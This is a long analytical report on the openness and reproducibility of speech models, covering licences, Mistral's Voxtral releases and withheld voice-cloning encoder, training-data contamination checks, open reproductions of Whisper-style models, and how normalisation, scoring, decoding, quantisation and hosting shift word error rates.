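| Voxtral TTS (Mistral, March 2026) | Weights, 20 preset voices | The part that copies new voices, training data | CC BY-NC 4.0, non-commercial | Open-weight, with a part missing |
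| Voxtral 3 (Mistral, October 2026) | Text normaliser, API access | All weights | None for the public | Closed |
| Flash v2.5 (ElevenLabs) | API access | Everything else | None for the public | Closed |

### Non-commercial and capped licences

Six of the nine rows are open-weight models, but their licences differ widely. Mistral's first Voxtral models can be used in commercial products, while the weights of MusicGen and Voxtral TTS carry a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and so doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. MusGO still gives MusicGen a full grade for licensing, because its criterion also accepts licences that suit the context.

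Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, reports that Fish Audio allows free commercial use of its speech synthesis model Drama 3 only by companies that take in less than $500,000 a year from all their business. A company that wants to host the model and sell speech from it to others needs a separate licence. IBM offers its small speech recogniser Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC in two versions, one under Apache 2.0 and one for non-commercial use only, so the product name shows which licence applies only if it includes the version's suffix.

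In speech synthesis, licence restrictions on recordings can also end up applying to the model. Mistral's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, attributes the non-commercial licence to the preset voices, which come from speech collections under the same terms, and concludes that the model inherits that licence. A developer could instead license the voices and the weights separately, as Meta did with MusicGen's code and weights, so this reasoning explains Mistral's choice but doesn't show that it was the only option.

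*Beyond Controllability* (2026) compares the variety of voices that different speech synthesis models produce. Its list of licences applies the non-commercial terms of one model, CapSpeech-NAR, to all speech the model generates and even to statistics derived from that speech. This is a cautious reading, since it is far from obvious that a licence on a model's weights can govern an average computed from its output.

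The materials used to test a model can carry restrictions too. Parler-TTS and Qwen3-TTS, two other models in the same comparison, are licensed under Apache 2.0, but one of the programs used to measure how alike two voices sound has a non-commercial licence, as do several of the speech datasets. A university group can rerun such a test without trouble, while a company that audits voice models for paying clients would have to check the terms of the test materials as well as the model's. It might have to replace some of those materials, which would change the test.

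### How the Voxtral label changed

Mistral, a French AI company, has used the name Voxtral for its speech models since July 2025. It has changed their release terms several times, and the latest generation is closed.

The Voxtral line began with Voxtral Small, which has 24 billion weights, and Voxtral Mini, which has 3 billion. VentureBeat's *Mistral's Voxtral goes beyond transcription with summarization, speech-triggered functions* reports that Mistral released both under Apache 2.0, and quotes the company's complaint that existing voice systems were "unreliable, proprietary, and too brittle for real-world use". Mistral's *Model weights* page links to downloads of both models.

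Mistral still kept part of the Voxtral line closed, offering a third model, Voxtral Mini Transcribe, only through its API, according to TestingCatalog's *Mistral released Voxtral*. Slator's *Mistral Debuts Open-Source Voxtral for AI Speech Translation and Transcription* reports that Voxtral Small and Voxtral Mini Transcribe had the best transcription scores, ahead of Whisper and models from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could download Voxtral Small and rerun its tests, but they could not check Voxtral Mini Transcribe's scores this way, because the downloadable Voxtral Mini was a different model.

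In March 2026 Mistral released Voxtral TTS, a speech synthesis model with about 4 billion weights. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) notes the change from Apache 2.0 to a non-commercial licence. Businesses had to use the API, which cost $0.016 per 1,000 characters.

On 20 October 2026, Mistral launched Voxtral 3, a set of three transcription models and a speech synthesis model. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), an article on a French site that tests claims about AI, reports, based on the licences in Mistral's documentation, that none of the four can be downloaded, a first for the Voxtral line. Bartlett also found none of them on Hugging Face. Two of the transcription models were developed from text models whose weights Mistral does publish, Mistral Small 4 and Ministral 3B.

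In *Voxtral 3*, Mistral still advertises control over the model, inviting organisations to run the models on their own infrastructure so that they can decide where their recordings go. Le Recul found that customers have to contact the sales team to do this. A private installation gives a paying customer some of the advantages of a download, but the public gets none of them, so Voxtral 3 is a closed model for outside researchers.

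Mistral's technical account *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, dated 1 December 2026, describes the models' architecture and four phases of training. With it, Mistral released the program that normalises transcripts in many languages before scoring. Mistral tested the models on FLEURS, a public speech collection with about three hours of recordings per language. On the 45 languages that all seven systems in the comparison support, Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 and a Microsoft system each had an average word error rate of about 4%, compared with about 15% for Whisper large-v3. Outsiders can recreate the test from the public recordings and the normaliser, but they have to send the recordings to Mistral's servers to get the transcripts.

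Voxtral's label changed from one version to the next, as it did for Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models. If a benchmark table lists "Voxtral" without a version, readers can't tell whether they could rerun the test.

### Voice models with a part missing

Voice cloning means making a speech synthesis model imitate a particular person from a short recording. Voxtral TTS does this in three steps, which Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Voxtral TTS*, describe in detail:

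1. An encoder compresses a recording of 3 to 30 seconds into a sequence of codes, with 12.5 frames for each second and 37 codes in each frame.
2. The main network reads these codes, followed by the text to be spoken, and produces new codes for the same voice speaking that text.
3. A decoder turns the new codes into sound.

The public download of Voxtral TTS lacks the encoder, so users can choose among the 20 preset voices but cannot add their own. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, any attempt to supply a recording fails with an error message that the encoder weights are "not available in the open-source checkpoint", according to vLLM's guide, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*.

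The announcements did not make it easy to discover that part of the model was missing from the release. Liu and colleagues present voice cloning as the model's main strength and say that Mistral releases the weights, without mentioning the missing part. VentureBeat reported that Mistral was releasing the full weights. The model card says the model is easy to adapt to new voices, but directs anyone who wants to customise a voice to Mistral's own platform. Slator did report the limit.

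Outsiders cannot reproduce most of the published results without the missing encoder. In the best-known test, native speakers compared pairs of clips without knowing which model had made each one, and preferred Voxtral TTS's imitation to that of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. Mistral used only two speakers for each of nine languages, and the rate ranged from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish. Outsiders cannot use the public weights to check whether other speakers would give similar results.

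Speaker similarity measures the same ability automatically. A separate model turns the original and synthetic voices into two lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the lists match. The paper also compares Mistral's encoder and decoder with Mimi, a rival speech compression system, by compressing real recordings and measuring how well each system restores them.

| Published result for Voxtral TTS | What an outsider can do with the public weights |
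|---|---|
| Listeners preferred its cloned voices to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons | Cannot rerun it, because the model cannot take in a new voice |
| Speaker similarity of 0.786 in English, against 0.489 for Flash v2.5 | Cannot rerun it, for the same reason |
| Speech compression better than Mimi's at a similar data rate, with a word error rate of 10.66% against 11.01% | Cannot rerun it, because it starts by encoding real recordings |
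| Word error rate of 0.63% on English test sentences | Can measure the preset voices, which is a different test if the original used supplied voices |
| Listeners preferred its default voices to those of Flash v2.5 in 58.3% of comparisons | Can repeat it only if the voices Mistral used are among the 20 presets |

Researchers can still check the results in the first two rows by cloning voices through Mistral's paid service, but this option may not last. Mistral's *Voxtral TTS* documentation page lists the model as deprecated since 31 October 2026 and directs new users to the closed Voxtral Mini TTS 3. Once Mistral switches the old model off, nobody outside the company will be able to clone a voice with it, including people who have downloaded its weights.

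On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech synthesis system that can imitate a voice from a short clip and produce up to 90 minutes of conversation. On 5 September it deleted the speech synthesis code from the project's official repository. In a note there, Microsoft wrote that it had found people using the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose, and cited its commitment to responsible AI. It did not describe those uses in the note.

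After the removal, the weights stayed on Hugging Face and other people kept copies of the code. Anyone rerunning Microsoft's published tests now has to use an unofficial copy, which may differ from the version that produced the scores. Microsoft has since released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller speech synthesis model, and added ready-made voices to it.

There is a clear case for holding back voice cloning, because criminals can use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative or a bank customer without the consent of the person whose voice they copy. Microsoft's note suggests that misuse was already happening. Mistral's model card gives no reason for leaving out the encoder. The company may have been concerned about impersonation or may have wanted to sell voice customisation as a service, but nothing it has published shows which.

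How much protection withholding the encoder provides depends on what other cloning tools are available. Bartlett lists Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, a downloadable voice-cloning model that is licensed under Apache 2.0 and needs only 2.5 gigabytes for its weights. A fraudster who cannot clone a voice with Voxtral TTS can use another model, but a researcher who wants to check the 68.4% figure has no substitute for the encoder. A developer may still reasonably decline to release another cloning tool. It could then publish the clips from its listening tests, with the speakers' permission, so that others could judge them without the encoder.

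## What can outsiders not check when training data are undisclosed?

Anyone can download Whisper and transcribe a test recording with it, but only OpenAI can check whether that recording was in the training data, because the company did not publish the 680,000 hours of speech it used to train the first Whisper models. Test material in the training data, known as contamination, can make a model score better than it would on new recordings. Outsiders also cannot retrain the model on the same data, so they cannot tell how much of a good score comes from the architecture, the data or the training method.

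### Searching public data for test material

A developer can contaminate a speech test by training on its recordings. The transcripts can also leak as text, if a language model built into the speech system was trained on them. Two of the most widely used tests are exposed to leaks of text. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks of Project Gutenberg texts, and many Common Voice volunteers read sentences from Wikipedia. Developers routinely train language models on both sites.

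Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, measured the overlap with the Pile, EleutherAI's public text collection. For LibriSpeech they went book by book:

1. They used the dataset's metadata to trace its 11,126 development and test utterances to 210 books.
2. They searched the Pile for near-copies of those books with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many of the pieces in two texts are shared.
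3. They checked candidate pairs by hand and found that a similarity above 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1) meant the same book, give or take small differences in wording.

The books found in the Pile contain the transcripts of 6,873 utterances, or 62% of the total. An exact-sentence search for Common Voice found 10,388 of 32,796 sentences, or 32%. The true figure is probably higher, because the search misses a sentence if even one word differs.

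Other groups look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that appear in both the test and the training data. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) searched 17 million training transcripts for runs of ten tokens from TED-LIUM3, a test made from TED talks, and removed the 286 transcripts that matched. They describe this check for only one of their 21 test sets, but they published identifiers for their training recordings, so others can check the rest.

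*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a broader search of the text used to generate synthetic training speech. The researchers accepted matches as short as six tokens and flagged 0.4%, 2.5% and 7.7% of three sets of spoken questions, though many matches were false alarms. To test whether the flagged questions had raised the scores, they removed them and compared the new score with the average score after 100 random removals of the same size. They needed this comparison because dropping any 23 questions from a set of 300 shifts the accuracy a little. The difference was at most about two percentage points and was rarely statistically significant. Adding the synthetic data had raised accuracy on the same test by between 3.7 and 19 points, so leaked questions explain little of the gain.

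### Signs that remain without the data

When the developer withholds the data, researchers have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. One common sign is perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens) / (number of words))

A perplexity of 100 means roughly that each word of the text was as hard for the model to predict as a choice between 100 equally likely words. Perplexity is often lower on text from the model's training data.

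Tseng and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of text models trained on the Pile, when they already knew which LibriSpeech sentences had leaked into it. Pythia predicted the leaked sentences slightly better than the others, but so did simple n-gram language models trained on none of the sentences. This suggests that the leaked sentences were easier to predict regardless of the leak, so the method gave no clear answer even in a case where the leak was known.

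To isolate the effect of leaked test sentences, the team trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the training text included 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences. In one pair, the books lowered perplexity on the leaked sentences from 126.3 to 123.8. Adding 82 other audiobook texts instead lowered it by only about 0.6, so most of the change came from the test sentences. Training on up to four times as much text did not reduce the effect.

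The team then built speech recognisers from the largest models, which have 6.9 billion weights. The contaminated model still gave leaked sentences higher probabilities, but this barely affected the error rates. On leaked sentences, WER fell in two of the four LibriSpeech evaluation sets and rose in the other two. A likely reason is that the sound rules out most wrong transcripts, so a small preference for a familiar sentence seldom changes the choice. The result suggests that leaked text alone does little to distort speech recognition scores. It is weaker evidence about models trained on the test recordings together with their transcripts, because the team kept the speech encoder, the part that processes the sound, fixed throughout. It also offers little evidence about spoken question answering, where a memorised answer helps much more.

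Closed models are even harder to examine. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) cites a quiz-based study that found signs of LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM3 in GPT-4's training data. The paper also warns that closed models often have safeguards against reproducing training text word for word, which can hide memorisation. A positive quiz result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. For text models, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reviews evidence that probability-based signals can be weak in modern systems and that small changes in wording can reverse the result.

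Outsiders can also look for contamination by changing the test. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) does this for vision-language models, which take in images and text. It alters the meaning of test items and looks for models that do well on the originals but fail on the altered versions. A speech equivalent would need new recordings in which the right answer has changed, and good synthetic voices now make those cheap to produce.

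Researchers can also use recordings that are newer than the model. *Prosody-to-Text* (2026), a study of how much text a model can recover from muffled speech, used models adapted from Whisper. The test clips came from YODAS, a collection of YouTube speech published two years after Whisper. Some of the videos could still be older than the model, so the study added 1,000 clips from an animated series first shown in 2023. The WER was 36.7% on the YouTube clips and 60.0% on the series. Contamination could have contributed to that gap, but so could the difference between everyday speech and voice acting. Even when a newer test rules out contamination, it does not show how much contamination helped on the old one. The West Frisian speech test in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* does not depend on dating the material, because it uses previously unpublished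 text.

### Open counterparts to closed recipes

Several groups have tried to match well-known speech models using data that others can obtain. *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023) introduced OWSM, the Open Whisper-style Speech Model, and OLMoASR followed in 2025. *LLaSO* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open audio-language model, and *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open speech synthesis model.

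| Open model | Measured against | Hours of training speech | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWSM v3.1 medium | Whisper medium | 180,000 against 680,000 | Average WER in English 7.7% against 8.1%; average error in ten other languages 15.2% against 12.6% |
| OLMoASR medium.en | Whisper medium.en | 440,000 against about 438,000 | Average WER 12.8% against 12.4% on short recordings, 11.0% against 10.5% on long ones |
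| LLaSO-Base | Kimi-Audio | 89,500 against a proprietary collection | Overall score 0.72 against 0.65 on LLaSO's own benchmark; 2.58 against 3.35 out of 5 on questions about recordings |
| Raon-OpenTTS-1B | Qwen3-TTS | 510,000 against about 5 million | WER 1.78% against 1.46%; similarity to the original voice 0.749 against 0.715 |

The OWSM and OLMoASR averages come from different test sets and cannot be compared with each other.

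Peng, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *OWSM v3.1*, combined existing public speech collections and replaced Whisper's encoder with a newer design. OWSM did well where it had plenty of data. In Japanese, it trained on 18,900 hours to Whisper's 7,100, and its character error rate was 7.9%, compared with Whisper's 25.3%. In Polish, it trained on 300 hours to Whisper's 4,300, and its word error rate was 25.2%, compared with Whisper's 6.8%. It was far behind in translation into English, scoring 20.1 to Whisper's 34.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations (higher is better).

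Because the recipe is public, readers can also check the team's explanation of its own progress. The medium model's average English WER fell from 9.6% in version 3 to 7.7% in version 3.1, which Peng, Tian and colleagues present as evidence for the new encoder. They also mention that version 3 had learned from badly formatted transcripts of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, which they dropped for version 3.1. On the *Wall Street Journal* test, WER fell from 13.4% to 3.5%. That drop accounts for 1.1 of the 1.9 points of improvement in the nine-test average, so more than half the improvement probably came from repairing the data.

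To build OLMoASR, Ngo and colleagues kept Whisper's architecture but changed the training data. They wrote their own training program because OpenAI had not published one, and they changed some settings to suit their hardware. They gathered three million hours of English audio from the internet and kept one million. After they increased their largest model's training data from 440,000 to 680,000 hours, it came within 0.4 points of the first large version of Whisper on short recordings.

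Their most useful result concerns data cleaning. A small model trained on everything in English had a WER of 37.2%. When they removed recordings whose uploaded transcript disagreed too much with a machine transcript, the same model reached 20.7% with less than half the data. Increasing the cleaned data twentyfold, in a slightly larger model, improved WER by only 2.1 points. Outsiders could not learn any of this from Whisper's weights.

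In LLaSO, Sun and colleagues' model scored higher than Kimi-Audio overall because it did well on tasks such as recognising accents and detecting synthetic speech, but it was clearly worse at answering spoken questions. The benchmark comes from the same collections as the training data, which favours their model, though they kept the test items separate.

LLaSO is also less open than its description suggests. Its speech encoder comes from OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, and its language model is Meta's Llama 3.2. An outsider can repeat the LLaSO team's part of the training but cannot search all the data behind the model, because neither OpenAI nor Meta has published its training data.

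For Raon-OpenTTS, Kim and colleagues at the game company KRAFTON and several universities trained the design of an earlier open model, F5-TTS, on about five times as much speech. At the same model size, the word error rate on a standard test fell only from 2.04% to 1.95%. Enlarging the model to a billion weights lowered it to 1.78%. The team left Common Voice out of the training data because the test draws on it, and outsiders can confirm the omission from the published list of sources.

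The test used Whisper large-v3 to measure word error rate (WER). Real human recordings had a WER of 2.14%, worse than several of the synthetic voices, so a lower WER at this level may mean only that the speech is easier for Whisper to transcribe. Whisper large-v3 also transcribed more than half of the hours in the team's data pool, which could give the team's model a slight advantage on this test.

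### Training on other models' outputs

Even a published dataset can depend on a closed model. In *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Deitke, Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington argued that the strongest open-weight vision-language models relied heavily on synthetic data from closed ones. They said developers were in effect distilling closed models into open ones, and that researchers still did not know how to build a strong model from scratch. The Molmo team instead trained on transcripts of people describing images aloud. *Molmo2* (2026) makes the same argument about video and presents new datasets made without closed vision-language models.

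Speech developers depend on other models in similar ways. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* describes a training stage for which the researchers collected about 500,000 spoken questions and had GPT-4o write and speak the answers. Sun and colleagues took some of LLaSO's question-answer pairs from OpenOrca, a public collection of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone can download those answers, but once OpenAI retires the original models, nobody outside the company can use them to regenerate the answers. If a closed model has memorised test material, its answers can also carry that material into an open model's training data, where a search for exact matches may miss it.

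### Why recordings are hard to publish

Only one of the 16 music generators that MusGO assessed earned a full grade for its data, and speech developers face many of the same obstacles to publishing theirs. One recording can involve copyright in the words, the speaker's rights as a performer and the rights of whoever made the recording. It is also personal data under EU law if the speaker can be identified, and a voice can identify someone even after their name is removed from the file. Models can now clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, so publishing thousands of hours of recordings of named or recognisable speakers exposes them to a risk of cloning that publishing only their words would not.

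Creative Commons licences partly avoid the copyright problem. For *YODAS v3*, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million hours of audio in 147 languages from YouTube videos that the uploaders had put under such a licence. They describe it as the largest open speech dataset, though some companies' private collections exceed 10 million hours. But an uploader's licence does not show that everyone who speaks in the video agreed to the use of their voice. Human subtitles also make up only 3.7% of the data. Most of the transcripts are YouTube's automatic subtitles, so a closed system supplied much of the training material here too.

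Publicly available speech data can still come with restrictions. *OWLS* (2025), which describes larger successors to OWSM, says that all the base collections are publicly accessible but that licences restrict some of them. Raon-OpenTTS's data pool includes material for non-commercial use only.

Many teams avoid redistributing audio by publishing only a list of identifiers. Ngo and colleagues released the IDs of their recordings and recommend them for academic research only, because of unresolved legal and privacy questions. This practice benefits speakers, because a video that its owner deletes also drops out of any later copy of the dataset. But two groups that download the same list a year apart will get different data, which makes results harder to reproduce. Kim and colleagues started from one such list, YouTube-Commons, whose transcripts were unreliable. They had to fetch the audio,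 remove background music, separate the speakers and transcribe everything again to get 335,000 usable hours.

### How much should developers have to release?

The case against requiring developers to publish training data is stronger for audio than for text, and OWSM shows one drawback of such a requirement. Peng, Tian and colleagues trained one small model only on the 70,000 hours with the loosest licences and another of the same design on all 180,000. The restricted model had a slightly lower WER on LibriSpeech's easier test (2.1% against 2.5%) but a much higher one on telephone conversations (31.5% against 17.4%). A rule that allowed only freely shareable recordings would probably have produced recognisers that work well on audiobooks and badly on phone calls. Developers might also respond by keeping their weights private, which would leave outsiders with less than they have now.

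The measured effects of contamination have been modest so far. Leaked transcripts changed WER by a few tenths of a point in either direction, and leaked questions changed accuracy by about two points. Both figures come from researchers who controlled their own training data, but nobody can say whether they hold for a commercial model trained on millions of hours of undisclosed data.

Developers could help others check for contamination without publishing any recordings. They could search their training data for n-grams from common speech tests and report the method and matches, or let outsiders submit test transcripts to a search tool. Keeping test sets private also reduces the risk of contamination. Outsiders would still need the recordings to rebuild a model, because the comparisons in OWSM and OLMoASR that separated the effects of data from those of architecture required them.

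## Can a published score be reproduced when the weights are public?

Rerunning a test requires no training data, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to repeat its published scores. Some testers have come within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Others have missed by several points with the same weights and recordings, because software, settings and scoring rules also affect the result.

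### What has to match besides the weights

Peng and colleagues sort the nine conditions in their formula for a score into two "contracts", lists that a tester fixes and records before a run. The execution contract covers how the model runs, and the scoring contract covers the test data and what happens to the model's output.

| Contract | Condition |
|---|---|
| Execution | Model, down to the exact revision of the checkpoint |
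| Execution | Inference software, including the code that connects it to the model |
| Execution | Hardware |
| Execution | Precision of the weights |
| Execution | Inference settings |
| Scoring | Test recordings and reference transcripts, in a fixed version |
| Scoring | Rule for extracting the answer from the output |
| Scoring | Normalisation |
| Scoring | Metric code and method of averaging |

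An open-weight release supplies only the first of these. Unless the developer also publishes the other eight, outsiders have to guess them.

Peng and colleagues treat two scores as directly comparable only if the relevant conditions match or belong to a class declared compatible in advance. In their system, SURE-EVAL, even updating the normaliser creates a new result with its own record and leaves the old one unchanged. AI agents read the documentation and choose among registered procedures, but fixed programs do all the scoring, so an agent can't invent a scoring rule during a run.

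### Getting the model to run

A model has to run before anyone can match the settings. Peng and colleagues had the coding agent Codex install 18 public speech releases and counted an installation as successful only if the software loaded without errors, the program found the right weights, the model processed a sample, and the output was in a format that the scoring programs could read.

The six releases that Codex got running only with the structured workflow were two speech recognisers, two speech synthesis models and two systems that track who is speaking. One of the recognisers was Whisper large-v3-turbo, a faster version of one of the best-known speech models. Peng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to unusual software requirements, odd file layouts, model-specific commands and outputs that needed conversion.

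They tried each release once and warn that the counts do not measure reliability over repeated runs. Still, all six differences favoured the workflow, which would happen only once in 64 times if each one were a coin toss. The weights were public in every case, so the obstacles were packaging and instructions. A developer could remove most of the difficulty by publishing a working software environment with the weights.

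### How normalisation changes the score

Suppose the six-word reference transcript is "I paid twenty dollars uh yesterday" and the model writes "I paid $20 yesterday." Most readers would accept this as correct, but a program that compares the two texts exactly counts four errors. "$20" doesn't match "twenty", "dollars" and "uh" are missing, and "yesterday." with its full stop doesn't match "yesterday".

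Each row below adds one more kind of normalisation to the row above it.

| Normalisation | Reference | Output | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I paid twenty dollars uh yesterday | I paid $20 yesterday. | 4/6 = 67% |
| Capitals and full stops removed | i paid twenty dollars uh yesterday | i paid $20 yesterday | 3/6 = 50% |
| Fillers removed | i paid twenty dollars yesterday | i paid $20 yesterday | 2/5 = 40% |
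| Numbers and currency in one format | i paid $20 yesterday | i paid $20 yesterday | 0/4 = 0% |

The reference also shrinks from six words to four, so one wrong word adds 17 points in the top row and 25 in the bottom row. Which row is right depends on the purpose. A captioning company would rather leave out "uh", but a linguist who studies hesitation needs it.

Many researchers use the normaliser that OpenAI published with Whisper, but it can cause correct transcripts to be scored as wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) gives examples. If the reference is "It's twelve twenty-five" and the model writes "It's 12:25", the normaliser turns the reference into "it is 1225" and the output into "it is 12 25", which makes two errors in three words. It also merges "One hundred, two, one, one" into the number 10211, so a model that correctly writes "100, 2, 1, 1" gets an error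 rate of 400%.

Such cases are rare in ordinary speech, and the effect on a whole test is smaller. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper large-v3 on 1,842 English recordings from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. The WER ranged from 7.64% to 8.77%, depending on whether the reference wrote numbers as words or digits and whether they normalised the numbers in the reference, the output or both. On a small set of Polish parliamentary recordings, normalising the numbers on both sides cut Whisper's WER from 15.34% to 13.32%.

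A gap of one or two points can reverse a comparison. Kacprzak and Fraś also prompted Whisper with spelled-out numbers, which made it write numbers as words. Against the spelled-out English reference, without number normalisation, the prompted version seemed slightly better than the unprompted one (8.38% against 8.46%). Once they normalised the numbers in both texts, it was clearly worse (8.36% against 7.87%). The same reversal happened in Polish.

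This problem is more likely in languages other than English, because Whisper's normaliser converts numbers only in English. Kacprzak and Fraś had to write a Polish version. The effect also varies between languages. Written out, the year 1984 is one word in German, three in English and six in French, so a model that writes "1984" makes that many errors against a spelled-out reference.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing Whisper, notes that the company developed the normaliser alongside the model, so it might correct for Whisper's peculiarities. The paper compares it with a normaliser from an independent project, FairSpeech. The two gave similar results on most datasets, but on three, OpenAI's lowered the error rate significantly more for Whisper than for other models, mainly because it ignored differences in contractions such as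 "you're" and in how numbers were written.

Testers also revise their scoring rules. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes a normaliser that starts from Whisper's and adds rules for phone numbers, clock times, spelled-out names and units. The company introduced it in February 2026 and changed it in April and May, so a model's score could change even if the model didn't. Artificial Analysis also corrected the reference transcripts. One VoxPopuli transcript had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries", so a correct transcription was counted as an error.

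### Counting and averaging

The program that counts the errors can also affect the score. *Stringalign* (2026) compares six scoring programs on one collection of transcripts, and their word error rates range from 34% to 51%. Some are meant for text from scanned documents, and the programs differ in what they count as a word. Jiwer and MeetEval, which speech researchers use, gave 51.2% and 49.0%. The gap would probably be smaller on transcripts normalised before scoring, since little punctuation and few unusual characters would remain.

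The score also depends on how errors are averaged. Take one clip of 2 words with one error and another of 98 words with one error. Dividing all the errors by all the words gives an error rate of 2%. Averaging the two clips' error rates, 50% and about 1%, gives 25.5%. Both methods are in use. The company CASABLANCA, which tests recognisers on German speech, averages over clips, while Artificial Analysis uses a third method, weighting each recording by its duration.

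### Software and settings

The program that runs a speech recogniser controls how the model picks its words. Greedy decoding takes the most likely next piece of a word at each step. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the best one at the end. Whisper also needs rules for long recordings, because it can process only 30 seconds at once.

OpenAI's software adds several such rules. It retries with more randomness when a transcript looks improbable or repetitive, and it shows the model the text from the previous 30 seconds. OpenAI's paper *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* reports that, across seven collections of long recordings, the average WER was 11.0% with greedy decoding and 10.0% with all the rules switched on. Showing the model the previous text lowered the WER from 10.1% to 9.63% on one set of earnings calls, but raised it from 4.61% to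 6.16% on clips from a late-night television show.

Other programs run the same models differently. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) compared OpenAI's Whisper software with WhisperX, a faster alternative, on seven languages. WhisperX was slightly more accurate without any adjustment.

Argmax, a company that makes software for running Whisper on Apple devices, published a more detailed comparison in 2024. Argmax's *WhisperKit Transcription Quality* gives the WER of Whisper large-v2 on about five hours of LibriSpeech clips:

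| Version | WER | Clips on which it was no worse than OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 2.35% | 100% (by definition) |
| Argmax's software, full size (3,100 MB) | 2.77% | 96.6% |
| Argmax's software, compressed (949 MB) | 2.40% | 94.6% |

The compressed Argmax version has a better average than the other, but it did worse than the API on more clips, which anyone who relies on particular transcripts would notice. The table does not show that compression helped, because Argmax tested the two versions with different revisions of its code. Argmax also had to assume that OpenAI's API was running large-v2 with some undisclosed optimisations.

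Two careful groups using different software can get nearly the same score, at least on clear recordings of people reading aloud. *WhisperKit* (Durmus, Okan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Argmax's system, reports a WER of 1.93% for the original Whisper large-v3-turbo on LibriSpeech's easier test. Peng and colleagues, with their own software and an NVIDIA graphics card, got 1.95%.

### Precision

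Quantisation means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. The program divides each number x by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number and cuts it off at the limits of the format:

Q(x) = clip(round(x/s), minimum, maximum)

With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 12, and the program reads it back as 0.12. An 8-bit format can represent only 256 values, so the choice of scale matters. Some programs use one scale for a whole block of weights, and others use a separate scale for each part. Some set the scales for the model's intermediate results in advance, from sample recordings, while others compute them during the run.

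Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal (2025), in *Quantizing Whisper*, tried these options on Whisper-small with LibriSpeech's two test sets.

| Version of Whisper-small | WER, easier test | WER, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32-bit) | 3.48% | 11.88% |
| 8-bit with Optimum-Quanto, scales computed during the run | 3.41% | 10.65% |
| 8-bit with PyTorch, scales computed during the run | 3.72% | 13.67% |
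| 8-bit with Optimum-Quanto, scales set in advance | 5.95% | 15.92% |

"Whisper-small in 8-bit" could therefore mean a word error rate of 10.65%, 13.67% or 15.92% on the same recordings. One of the 8-bit versions beat the original, but this was probably specific to that model and test. When Söhler and colleagues applied the same method to two smaller Whisper models, the word error rate on the harder test rose from 12.87% to 14.72% for one and from 23.69% to 24.64% for the other.

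The top row of the table matters more for reproducibility. OpenAI reported a WER of 7.2% for Whisper-small on the harder test, but Söhler and colleagues got 11.88% at full precision. The 4.7-point gap is larger than the effect of any 8-bit method in the table. On the easier test, the two figures nearly agree (3.3% and 3.48%). A difference in normalisation should have affected both tests, so the cause is more likely how the model was run. Whisper may have got stuck repeating text on difficult recordings, which OpenAI's retry rule is meant to catch. The comparisons within the study are still useful because Söhler and colleagues kept the other conditions the same.

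Testing a compressed model only on easy recordings can also hide how much accuracy it lost. When Durmus and colleagues compressed Whisper large-v3-turbo from 1.6 to 0.6 gigabytes, its WER on LibriSpeech's easier test rose only from 1.93% to 1.96%. On earnings calls it rose from 11.55% to 12.35%, and on English recordings by Common Voice volunteers from 12.13% to 13.03%.

### The same weights on different hosts

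Hosting companies choose the software, settings and precision for their customers. Artificial Analysis sends the same eight hours or so of English audio to each host and scores every transcript with the same program. As of late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed these results for Whisper large-v3:

| Host | WER | Price per 1,000 minutes of audio |
|---|---|---|
| fal.ai | 4.07% | $6.78 |
| Groq | 4.49% | $1.85 |
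| Together AI | 4.53% | $1.50 |
| DeepInfra | 6.41% | $0.45 |
| Replicate | 10.06% | $3.04 |

The worst host made about two and a half times as many errors as the best. The cheapest host was one of the less accurate, but price is a poor guide to accuracy, since Replicate charged more than Groq and Together AI. The differences are large enough to affect comparisons with closed models. Deepgram's closed recogniser Nova-3 scored 5.18%, and Whisper did better than that on three of the five hosts and worse on the other two.

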